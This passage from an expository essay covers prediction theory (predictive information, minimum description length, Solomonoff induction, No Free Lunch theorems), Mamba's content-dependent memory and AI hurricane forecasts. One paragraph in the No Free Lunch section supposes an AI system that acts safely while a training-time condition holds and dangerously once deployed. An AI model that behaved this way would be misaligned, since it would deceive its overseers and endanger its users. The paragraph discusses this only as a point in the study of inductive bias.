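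The growth rate of predictive information also measures how much a predictor still has to learn, because it equals the predictor's extra expected loss on the next observation compared with a predictor that has seen an endless record. For the coin, this extra loss is about 1/(2N ln 2) bits after N flips, or 0.0007 bits after 1,000 flips.

Bialek and colleagues prove that if the statistics of a process don't change over time, predictive information grows more slowly than the record. The share of the record that matters for prediction therefore shrinks towards zero, even when predictive information grows without limit.

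### Estimating a summary from data

Causal states, predictive information and every point on the bottleneck curve depend on the joint distribution of past and future. Tishby and colleagues assume this distribution is known and do not address the problem of sampling it. Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume exact probabilities for sequences of every length. A predictor that has only a record of observations must first estimate these probabilities from it.

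Still and colleagues slide a window along the record, count how often each short past comes before each short future, and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. They then run the bottleneck algorithm with a very large β, which groups pasts that seem to have similar futures.

Pasts that predict the same future can look different by chance in a finite sample. In 100 flips of a fair coin, each of the eight possible three-flip pasts occurs about 12 times. Two sets of 12 fair flips have different numbers of heads 84% of the time, so a method that merged pasts only when their observed next-flip frequencies matched exactly could find eight states where there is one. It would also overestimate the mutual information between past and future.

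Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the error,

(kᴸ − 1)/(2 ln 2) · n/M bits,

where k is the number of different symbols, L the length of the futures, n the number of states and M the number of observations. They then choose the number of states with the highest corrected information. With two symbols, futures of length two and 96 observations, the correction is about 0.023 bits per state. A further state has to add more than that to the estimated predictive information to be worth including.

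They tested this on samples of 100 symbols with pasts of length three. For the golden mean process, the method correctly chose two states and estimated their entropy at 0.938 bits, close to the true 0.918. For the even process it chose three, with an entropy of 1.303 bits. The extra state corresponds to the past 111, which doesn't show whether the current run of 1s is even or odd in length. More data would not remove this state, because even exact probabilities for three-symbol pasts give the same three states. A longer window makes the problem rarer but leaves fewer observations of each past. There are 1,024 possible binary pasts of length ten, about ten times the number of symbols in the sample.

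The correction can also hide real structure. A coin that repeats its previous face 55% of the time has 0.007 bits of mutual information between one flip and the next. With fewer than about 300 observations, the correction for a single state is larger than this, so there may be no justification for keeping even the latest flip. The formula also assumes that sampling errors are small, and the two test processes are far simpler than most real data.

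Still and colleagues conclude that correctly inferring a process like the even process requires models with hidden states. A model that tracks a running parity needs only two states and no window.

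## How can a learner judge an imperfect model by past data alone?

A learner choosing between a ten-symbol window and a two-state model can compare them only on the data it already has. Manfred accepts that this means grading models by how well they reproduce the past. But a table that lists every past observation would get a perfect grade and still not help predict the next one, so the grade must also take the model's size into account.

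### Charging for the model

A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then stating what the model fails to predict. Its length is

L(model) + L(data | model),

where the second part is the model's log loss on the data. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that makes this total shortest, a principle called minimum description length (MDL). A table of 1,000 coin flips leaves nothing unexplained, but it takes 1,000 bits to state, so it saves nothing.

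Suppose 600 of the 1,000 flips land heads. A fair-coin model takes almost no space to state and has a loss of 1,000 bits. A model that picks the probability of heads from 16 evenly spaced values needs four bits to specify 19/32, the value nearest to 0.6, and has a loss of 971 bits, for a total of 975. Using ten bits to specify a more precise probability would reduce the loss by only about 0.1 bits and raise the total to 981, so the code penalises needless precision as well as needless parameters.

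If the length of the model weren't counted, a learner could always find an apparent pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 coin flips but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so if the coin is fair, the chance that any model at all shortens the sequence by more than 10 bits is below one in a thousand. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, prove the same for any source a program can compute. The chance that the shortest two-part description is more than c bits below the true source's log loss is at most 2⁻ᶜ.

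The charge is also a prior in another form. After the data x come in, a Bayesian predictor's weight for a hypothesis is proportional to w · p(x). As Vitányi and Li (2000) show in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, taking minus the logarithm turns the search for the largest weight into a search for the smallest value of

log₂(1/w) − log₂ p(x).

If a model that takes n bits to state has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, this equals the length of the two-part code. That length measures only bits, though some versions of the code also limit computing time.

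Chris Wallace and colleagues developed a closely related method, minimum message length (MML), without knowing of Solomonoff's work, which had inspired Rissanen. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) describes an MML message as an assertion, which states the parameters, followed by a detail, which encodes the data given those parameters. MML explicitly uses a prior. Strict MML also fixes in advance which parameter values a message may assert and which data sets go with each. Manfred later added a note to the 2015 post acknowledging that work on MML had already covered much of the same material.

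### Repairing a wrong model

Manfred's example shows how an imperfect model can compete even among programs that must print the data exactly. The program includes a list of the bits the model gets wrong and a short routine to flip those bits. How well the model competes depends on how long the list has to be.

Let the data have N = 1,000,000 bits, and let the model be wrong on a fraction P = 0.1 of them. Writing out the position of each error takes about 20 bits, so 100,000 errors would take nearly 2 million bits, twice the length of the data. It is much cheaper to number all the possible sets of 100,000 positions and state the number of the right one. This takes about

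N · [−P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂(1−P)] ≈ 469,000 bits.

The repaired model is therefore shorter than the raw data if the model's own description takes less than about 531,000 bits. A model that is wrong on only 1% of the bits needs about 81,000 bits of repairs, so its own description can take up to about 919,000 bits. Meeting this limit only means that the repaired model is shorter than a program that prints the data verbatim, and other models may be shorter still.

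Manfred's post uses a rougher count. It divides the data into chunks of L bits and records the number of errors in each chunk, then their positions, which takes "at most"

(N/L) · log₂(PL) + NP · log₂ L.

At L = 10 the first term is zero, because log₂ 1 = 0, and the second is about 332,000 bits. This can't be an upper bound, because there are about 2^469,000 possible sets of errors, far too many to tell apart with 332,000 bits.

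The first term is wrong because it treats every chunk as if it had the average number of errors. Ten-bit chunks average one error, but if errors fall at random, only 39% of chunks have exactly one. Another 35% have none, and 26% have two or more. An efficient code needs about 184,000 bits for these counts and 285,000 for the positions, which brings the total back to 469,000.

The correct figure, which comes from listing the model's errors efficiently, equals the log loss the model would have if it gave each prediction a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Each correct prediction would then add 0.152 bits to the loss, and each wrong one 3.32 bits. For a million bits of data with 100,000 errors, the total is 469,000 bits.

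The same numbers can be used to predict the next bit. A program needs 3.17 fewer bits of repairs if the model is right about that bit than if it is wrong. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights favor the model being right by 2^3.17 to 1, or about 9 to 1. Together, programs that allow no errors therefore give the model's prediction 90% confidence.

### Exact programs and noisy hypotheses

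Solomonoff induction has an equivalent form in which every hypothesis is probabilistic, so it can include models that allow for noise. Descriptions of it as a search for programs that reproduce the data perfectly, including Manfred's, can suggest otherwise.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give a short proof. Any program for a universal machine that prints anything consists of a code naming some simpler machine, followed by the input for that machine. One can therefore group the programs by the machine they name. Let ℓᵢ be the length of the code for machine i, and let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that this machine's output begins with x when coin flips decide its input. The sum over all exact programs becomes

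M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓᵢ) · Pᵢ(x).

Each Pᵢ is a probabilistic hypothesis, and the sum includes every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can compute. For example, one machine might run Manfred's imperfect model and use its random input to decide which 10% of the bits to flip. Researchers had known since 1970 that the two forms agree up to a constant factor, and Wood and colleagues showed that they define exactly the same set of priors.

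The mixture bound then gives

loss of Solomonoff induction ≤ ℓᵢ + log loss of hypothesis i,

an inequality that *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also states. An imperfect model thus competes by its length plus its log loss, the same total as in the two-part code. Noise doesn't put it at a disadvantage, because every program that prints the data exactly has to contain the noise somewhere.

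The two forms make the same predictions but require very different amounts of computation. For 12,500 flips of the coin that repeats its previous face 98% of the time, a program that prints the flips exactly must typically contain about 1,770 bits recording when the face changed, and a blind search would have to guess them all. The probabilistic hypothesis "repeats 98% of the time" is short, and a computer can calculate its log loss in one pass through the record. The supercomputer in Manfred's stock-market example failed at the harder task, which is searching for an exact program.

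### Grading each prediction before the answer

The model with the shortest two-part code doesn't always give the best prediction. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3, with weight 2/3, or 2/3, with weight 1/3. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the weighted average is 4/9. If the weights are right, using the single hypothesis instead of the average adds about 0.04 bits to the expected loss on the next flip.

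A learner can also be graded without stating a model. It predicts each observation from the earlier ones, then sees it, and its grade is the sum of its losses. This is called a prequential code. Every prediction is tested on data the learner had not yet seen, even though all the data are in the past.

For the 1,000 flips with 600 heads, a learner might give heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). Its total loss would be 975.6 bits, about 4.7 more than that of a model that had used 0.6 from the start. Those 4.7 bits, called the regret, are the extra loss from having to learn the probability. They play the same role as the model's length in a two-part code. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes another code, normalized maximum likelihood, which minimizes the largest possible regret. For 1,000 coin flips, its regret is about 5.3 bits for every sequence.

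Prequential codes are useful for neural networks, whose millions of parameters are awkward to describe directly. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) imagine a sender and a receiver who share the images in a training set but not their labels. Both start from the same untrained network and retrain it in the same way after each block of labels, so the receiver ends up with the same trained network as the sender without being sent its parameters. In tests on two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret correlated above 0.9 with the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. The theory covers networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and the correlations don't establish that a low regret causes good generalisation.

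### When every candidate is false

If all the candidates are false, as when a forecaster fits straight lines to smoothed prices, Bayesian weights can't settle on the truth, but they usually move towards the candidate with the lowest expected log loss. This is the candidate closest to the truth in relative entropy, which for a true distribution P and a model Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂[P(y)/Q(y)].

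The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the extra expected log loss from predicting with Q when P is correct. It is zero only if P and Q are the same.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only candidate hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Their relative entropies from the true distribution are 0.55 and 0.15 bits per flip, so the 0.8 hypothesis gains an average of 0.4 bits per flip over the other. After 50 flips, the 0.2 hypothesis still assigns the data a higher probability about 6% of the time. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, this would happen about once in two million runs. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use this pair of hypotheses in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* to show that learning can be much slower when the model is wrong.

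If the coin is fair, the two candidates are equally bad, but their weights don't stay equal. After 1,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 25. Each extra head or tail shifts the log odds between the candidates by 2 bits, so one ends up favoured by about 2⁵⁰ to 1. The Bayesian predictor then puts almost all its weight on a candidate that is no better than the other, although an equal mixture of the two would have given the correct probabilities.

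Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments show a more serious failure in ordinary linear regression, which models a quantity Y as a weighted sum of other measurements plus random noise. The true relationship involved four measurements, and the candidate models used from none to 50. All the models assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This was true in the first experiment, and Bayesian inference did very well.

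In the second, a fair coin decided the type of each data point. One type had every measurement and Y equal to exactly zero, with no noise. The other followed the same relationship as before but with twice the noise variance, so the average noise variance was unchanged. The noiseless points lie exactly on the correct line, and the four-measurement model with the correct coefficients was still the best candidate in both log loss and squared error. But the Bayesian weights moved to models with many more measurements. Over the first 100 observations, the Bayesian predictor had about three times the squared error of the best candidate and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but much more slowly when the candidates could use up to 100 measurements.

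Its log loss stayed good throughout, as the mixture bound requires. A single model in this family with near-best log loss also has near-best squared error, but a mixture may not. At the noiseless points all the measurements are zero, so models with different coefficients make nearly the same prediction there but disagree elsewhere. A mixture of overfitted models can therefore be confident at the noiseless points and uncertain at the others, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single candidate could. This improves the log loss, while the average prediction gets worse.

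The learner can fix this by learning more slowly from the data. It raises the probability each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying the hypothesis's weight by it. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the weights never change. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which tries a range of values on the past data. For each value, it adds up the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights. A mixture of hypotheses that disagree therefore scores poorly, even if their combined predictions are good.

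SafeBayes performed almost as well as standard Bayes when the noise assumption was true and far better when it was false. Half the points carried no useful information, so it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy, which is as good as one could expect. Choosing η by the mixture's own log loss didn't work, because this favours values close to 1. Several standard methods of model selection also had severe problems with the data.

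Grünwald and van Ommen call the design "evilly chosen" and say more study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data. They also say standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. The failure matters to learners that use their forecasts for other purposes, including Manfred's agent, because Manfred wanted to measure accuracy by expected utility.

### Settling for an almost shortest description

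Real learners rarely find the model with the shortest total description. They stop at one that seems short enough. Li and colleagues ask when this is safe, using the score

λ · L(model) + L(data | model).

A larger λ means a heavier penalty on the model. When a learner picks a single hypothesis, a Bayesian learning rate of η has the same effect as setting λ = 1/η. Li and colleagues assume that the true source is among the candidates and measure error by the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

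If λ is at least 1 and the chosen model's score is always within C bits of the best, for some fixed C, the total expected error over an endless sequence is finite, so the predictions approach the true probabilities. If λ is below 1, this guarantee fails. With λ = 1/2, for example, a table of 1,000 fair coin flips scores only about 500 bits, while the fair-coin model scores about 1,000. The learner can then choose a new table after every flip, predict the next flip with complete confidence, and be wrong half the time forever.

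A tolerance that grows with the data is unsafe for every λ. Suppose the learner accepts any model whose score is within 1% of the best. On fair coin flips, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 has a loss only about 0.7% higher than the true model's. With enough data, the learner may keep that model permanently. These are worst cases, and a learner may choose better models than its tolerance requires.

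Even the positive result is weak in practice, because the bound on total error is proportional to 2^(C/λ)/w, where w is the prior weight of the true source. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, 1/w is 2¹⁰⁰. A simplified version of Li and colleagues' construction shows how such large errors can arise. Suppose the data are an endless run of zeros, and there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights. One always predicts zero with certainty. Each of the other 1,023 does the same except at one step, different for each hypothesis, where it gives zero a probability of 1/2. A learner that picks a single best hypothesis and breaks ties badly could choose each of these 1,023 just before its mistake, losing 1 bit each time and 1,023 bits in total. The Bayesian mixture of all 1,024 loses less than 1 bit in total.

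## Can data alone tell a predictor what to keep?

Every method so far for choosing a summary or a model from data needs something that the data don't supply. Still and colleagues' algorithm needs a window length, a two-part code needs a language for stating models, and a Bayesian mixture needs prior weights. The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that a learner can't get these from the data, however much data it has.

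### Every answer fits equally often

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. A learner has seen three of its values: 4 at input 4, 8 at input 8 and 11 at input 11. The other 16 inputs could each have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them return 0 at input 0, exactly 19¹⁵ return 1, and so on for all 19 possible answers. In general, for a function with n inputs and k possible outputs, of which the learner has seen m values,

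kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each answer at any unseen input.

A Bayesian who gives all the functions equal prior weight therefore learns nothing about input 0. Each answer has probability 1/19 both before and after the data. The mutual information between seen and unseen values is zero, so every summary of the data is sufficient, even an empty one.

Most people would guess that the function returns 0 at input 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, if the arithmetic wraps around at 19, and it returns 9. Comparing flexibility doesn't favour the line, because the result depends on which family the cubic is placed in. There are only 361 lines, against 130,321 polynomials with powers up to x³, and 19 of those polynomials fit the three points, one for each possible answer at input 0. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and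 exactly one function in each family of 361 fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues built this cubic family after seeing the three values, so it looks rigged, but the values give no reason to prefer the lines.

The equal weights are not neutral either. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue that they amount to assuming that learning is impossible. In their example, someone predicts on three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for guessing from the earlier days. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Weighting the histories equally is the same as supposing that a fair coin decides each breakfast, so no rule can be expected to do better than chance.

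If all histories are equally likely, the best rule under log loss is to ignore the data and always give probability 1/2. This rule loses 1 bit per morning, and any other rule loses more on average. For example, a rule that always gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever outcome it predicts loses an average of 1.74 bits per morning.

### Learning from earlier problems

People may favour lines because lines have worked before, which suggests that a learner could acquire its inductive bias from earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies here. Suppose the learner has solved many problems like the one above and knows the complete function in each. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, the series of problems is itself a function, from each problem's place in the series to the number of its answer. However many of the earlier answers were lines, each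 of the 19¹⁹ possible answers to the next problem occurs in an equal number of the series that match those earlier answers.

The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those whose function returns that number survive. After inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function is correct on those three inputs. If all functions were equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of these survivors will survive a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. They do better only if functions like f(x) = x were more common from the start. This may be realistic, since molecules that arrange themselves into simple circuits would compute some functions much more often than others.

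Past success can't be the root justification of an inductive bias, because inferring future success from past success already requires one. A predictor that learns from experience what to keep always relies on an inductive bias as well. This qualifies Manfred's conclusion that a predictor has to learn a lot from its training data. In the earlier example, the future depends on whether 20 coin flips contain an odd number of heads. A learner that compares oddness with a thousand other rules, each right half the time, needs only about 20 cases to eliminate the others. A learner that gives equal weight to every possible table of outcomes has to see all 1,048,576 combinations of flips, because it can't infer the rest from the ones it has seen.

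Ebtekar and colleagues see the same ambiguity in AI safety. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training but no longer holds once people use the system. Safe responses in the training data then fit "be safe" and "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well. Only an inductive bias can favour one rule over the other.

### Simple data and simple models

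The number of possible functions doesn't determine which ones occur in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks tend to find simple rules, so one kind of learner can succeed on very different problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

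They first prove a No Free Lunch theorem of their own. For n random labels from C classes, every classifier's total log loss is, with high probability, at least about

n · log₂ C − (length of the classifier's own program).

A classifier can therefore beat chance on random labels by at most about as many bits as it takes to describe the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues then trained networks on tables of data from many fields and on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most of the tables and both image datasets, the networks' log loss, compressed parameters and code combined took far fewer bits than the labels alone. Such a large saving would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

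Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. These networks are designed to exploit relationships between neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table are not related in this way. The networks still predicted well on new cases. The researchers calculated an upper limit on the networks' error from their training error, their compressed size and the number of training examples, and this limit came close to the actual error rates. They also report that language models give simple sequences higher probability, even before training.

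They conclude that No Free Lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias. In their view, practitioners don't need to design a learner for each problem, because they can base much of the choice on data. If someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, there is a 99% probability that its error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out ones.

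This is a strong argument against hand-picking models, but it depends on the new examples coming from the same source as the old ones. It also doesn't guarantee that any of the 100 million models is good. If the labels were random, the test would correctly show that every model performs close to chance.

### Simple relative to what?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data and successful models share a simple structure, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Any prior can be turned into a code in which x takes about log₂(1/prior(x)) bits, so every prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Arguing from the past success of simple models means generalizing from earlier problems, which already requires an inductive bias.

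They propose to measure how accessible a predictor is from the information someone already has. For example, someone with no other resources has to write out all of *Hamlet* to specify its text, but a computer with internet access needs only a one-line command, and a person who knows the play by heart needs only the title. They call this available information the information vantage point, q. Solomonoff induction relative to q is the same mixture over all programs as before, except that every program can also read q. If q contains a software library, predictors that use the library have short programs and therefore large weights.

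In the example with 19 inputs, a short program can select f(x) = x after receiving a single value. To select the cubic before receiving all three values, a program would need to contain information equivalent to the missing values.

Let M_q be Solomonoff induction relative to q, let p be the code of a rival predictor, and let L be the total log loss on a sequence x. Define

I_q(p : x) = L(M_q, x) − L(M_(p,q), x),

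where M_(p,q) can read the rival's code as well as q. This is the number of bits that reading the rival's code would save, and so measures how much information about x the code contains beyond what q already supplies. Ebtekar and colleagues' Theorem 3 then gives

L(M_q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine that runs the programs. In words, a rival can win only by as much as its code already contains about the data, apart from the constant.

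The theorem follows from the mixture bound. When Solomonoff induction can read p, its mixture includes the short program "run p", so M_(p,q) loses at most c bits more than the rival. Substituting this into the definition gives the theorem, which, like the mixture bound, holds for every sequence x.

Suppose a rival predictor's code contains the next 1,000 flips of a fair coin. The rival predicts them perfectly and beats Solomonoff induction by about 1,000 bits, which is the amount of information its code has about the data. Now suppose another rival's code contains a million random digits unrelated to the data. The older bound, which uses the length of the rival's program, would allow this rival to win by more than a million bits. The bound in Theorem 3 does not count the random digits, because they don't help predict the data.

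A second theorem limits how anyone could produce a winning rival. If a program of r bits writes the rival's code, using q and any number of coin flips, the code contains on average at most about r bits of information about x beyond what q supplies. For example, a programmer who guesses the 1,000 flips at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting them all right. To apply this to human designers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a designer's thinking.

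They therefore answer No Free Lunch by comparing M_q with other methods. Nobody can be sure that M_q will predict well, but someone with the same information can't expect another method to do much better.

The theorem doesn't provide a method that anyone can run, because M_q, like ordinary Solomonoff induction, can't be computed. One can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and giving each n-bit program a share 2⁻ⁿ of the time, but competing with a 100-bit rival could then take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that rival. Ebtekar and colleagues don't analyze this trade-off between computing time and data. The theorem also applies only to log loss. If M_q had to name a single outcome at each step, some uncomputable sequence would make it wrong every time, although one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. And M_q keeps the entire past, so the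 theorem doesn't help a predictor choose a summary.

### Which universal machine?

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction can justify induction. A universal method should learn every pattern that a program can produce, and people should be able to use it. Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can meet both requirements. Advocates might reply that Solomonoff induction comes as close as possible, but Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method exists.

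Sterkenburg also objects that program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The usual defence is that any universal machine can emulate any other with a program of fixed length. If that program takes 100 bits in either direction, the total losses of the two versions of Solomonoff induction never differ by more than about 100 bits, which is negligible over a million observations. But the constant can be any size, and there may be little data. All 19 values of the function in the earlier example fit in 81 bits, so a 100-bit bound is too loose to be useful for them. Someone could also build a universal machine on which the cubic has a one-bit program and f(x) = x needs thousands of bits.

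Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite this critique, answer that q can include interpreters for every language the learner has access to. Switching languages then takes only the few bits needed to point to the right interpreter. This answer works well for a programmer whose computer already has many interpreters, because it replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a question about what information is available. It is weaker for a learner that starts with almost nothing, because q is then nearly empty and the machine determines most of the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest choosing a machine that is easy to build under the laws of physics. Sterkenburg's objection to such proposals is that an argument for one machine over another looks very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

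Sterkenburg also doesn't think the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Solomonoff induction eventually predicts well on any computable source because it gives every such source some weight, and it doesn't need to give simpler ones more.

Sterkenburg objects to the remaining claim, that Solomonoff induction can serve as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg argues that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of some version of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable machine and limits on computation. Calling a neural network such an approximation is therefore uninformative unless one also specifies the machine. Any such approximation also loses the guarantee over all programs. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a learner makes and what kinds of data they suit.

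Sterkenburg and Grünwald show how a learning method can be justified without a universal prior. Many standard methods take both data and a set of candidate models, and one can reasonably expect them only to do as well as possible given those candidates. Cross-validation, for example, keeps whichever candidate predicts best on held-out data. Averaged equally over all possible worlds, it does no better than a method that keeps the one that predicts worst. But for a given set of candidates, one can use learning theory to show that cross-validation is better, provided the data come from a stable source.

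On this view, someone has to defend the choice of candidates separately for each application. For instance, FuXi's designers could appeal to what meteorologists know about the atmosphere when choosing which quantities to keep at each level. That knowledge also rests on earlier inductions, so appealing to it wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who doubts all induction. But it gives forecasters specific assumptions to check, such as whether a quarter-degree grid is fine enough for tropical storms.

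## What happens when predictors learn what to keep?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps only a fixed-size set of numbers, its state. It combines the state with each new item to get the next state, then discards the item. The two-state model of the even process works the same way, except that its designer supplies the parity rule, while a recurrent network learns its rule from examples. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, instead use attention, which stores every earlier item within a window and uses them all for each prediction. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, point out that attention doesn't compress the past at all. This makes it effective, but training time grows with the square of the window's length.

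### Memory that depends on content

A network whose state is a single number h can update it by the rule

hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + b · xₜ,

where x is the new item. In S4, an earlier recurrent network, training sets a and b, which then stay the same at every step. Mamba, the network that Gu and Dao built, calculates them afresh from each item. In the simplest case,

a = e^(−Δ) and b = 1 − e^(−Δ),

where Δ depends on the item. If Δ is close to zero, the state hardly changes. If Δ is large, the new item replaces almost everything in it.

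Suppose 50 irrelevant items follow a useful one. With Δ fixed at 0.1, less than 1% of the useful item's contribution survives. With Δ fixed at 0.001, 95% survives, but the network barely recorded the item because b is only 0.001. A network that sets Δ to 5 for useful items and 0.001 for the rest records 99% of the useful item and, 50 steps later, still has 95% of what it recorded.

Gu and Dao tested this difference with a task called selective copying. The network reads a few items scattered among blanks and must then reproduce them in order. In an older version of the task the spacing never changes, so a network can succeed by learning a fixed delay. Selective copying uses random spacing, so a fixed delay doesn't work. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of memory in three network designs.

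| Network design | Same update for every item (S4) | Update depends on the item |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

The H3 and Mamba designs have gates, which multiply a layer's output by numbers calculated from the current item. Gates improve the S4 results, but they can't change how long an item stays in the state.

All these networks, including the ones that did badly, learned from examples of the same task. Training can adjust S4's parameters, but no parameter values let an S4 layer keep or skip an item based on its content. Gu and Dao built that ability into Mamba, and training then determined which items to keep.

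A second task tests whether a network that has seen "Harry Potter" once will predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Gu and Dao trained small networks on sequences of 256 items. Mamba solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million items, while no other network worked on sequences more than twice as long as those in training. Memory limits kept Gu and Dao from testing attention networks beyond 16,384 items.

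A network with a fixed update rule can't ignore extra data, so a longer context can make its predictions worse. When Gu and Dao trained networks on human DNA, Mamba's predictions improved as the context grew to a million bases, but HyenaDNA's got worse. Gu and Dao attribute this to HyenaDNA's update rule, which doesn't depend on content and so mixes in all of the input, including the noise.

Content-dependent memory still has a limit. For example, a network might read a directory of 1,000 people, each with a random seven-digit telephone number, and then a request for one of the numbers. Each number takes about 23 bits, and the request could be for any of them, so the network has to keep all 23,000 bits to answer reliably. If its state can hold only 10,000 bits, its average loss on the answer is at least 13 bits, whatever rule it has learned. Full attention avoids this loss by keeping the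 whole list, so it has the advantage when a task needs exact recall of arbitrary details. Many hybrid language models of 2025 and 2026 use recurrent layers with content-dependent updates for most of the network and attention in the remaining layers, which can look up exact items.

Exact recall matters less in many ordinary language tasks. In 2023, Gu and Dao's 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3% on a set of standard language tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer more than twice its size trained on the same amount of text. The tests use fairly short passages, so they don't show how the two models compare on long documents.

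### Hurricanes on a coarse grid

Learned weather models also describe the atmosphere with a fixed number of values. Points on a typical quarter-degree grid are about 28 km apart, which is too coarse to capture a hurricane's inner core, where the strongest winds blow. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested four such models on the storms of 2023. They found that the models predicted the storms' paths about as well as the best operational models, but concluded that the learned models' intensity forecasts needed correction or a new design.

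Google DeepMind's earlier weather models had the same weakness. According to *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025), the company's researchers responded by training a new model on both general weather data and records of past cyclones. The general data come from ERA5, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' reconstruction of the weather since 1940. The model treats a storm's recorded maximum wind like an extra grid point, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It starts each forecast from the European Centre's description of the current atmosphere, without the fine detail that specialised hurricane models use.

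The model adds random perturbations inside the network to produce 50 possible outcomes for each storm. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) describes the underlying method, FGN, which combines four separately trained networks and trains them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast that gives a range of outcomes, the score is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|,

where y is what happened, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average. Lower is better. Unlike log loss, the CRPS takes account of how far a forecast was from the outcome.

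If a storm is equally likely to have winds of 60 or 140 knots (a knot is 1.85 km/h), a forecast of 100 knots has the lowest expected squared error, even though winds of 100 knots won't occur. Under the CRPS, where lower is better, a forecast that puts half its outcomes at 60 and half at 140 scores 20, while one that puts them all at 100 scores 40. Training on the CRPS therefore rewards a network for keeping the possibility of an intense storm. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), FGN predicted storm tracks three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast, an earlier Google model, did two days ahead.

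The National Hurricane Center compared DeepMind's model with its own official forecasts and with physics-based models over the 2025 season. The table shows average Atlantic forecast errors from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), *Forecast Verification Report*, with distances converted to kilometres. The baseline uses only the storm's current behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms.

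| Forecast | Track, 3 days (km) | Track, 5 days (km) | Wind, 3 days (knots) | Wind, 5 days (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Official forecast | 151 | 312 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| European global model (physics-based) | 190 | 323 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| US global model, GFS (physics-based) | 238 | 671 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| US hurricane model, HAFS-A (physics-based) | 198 | 334 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
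| Baseline | 544 | 794 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

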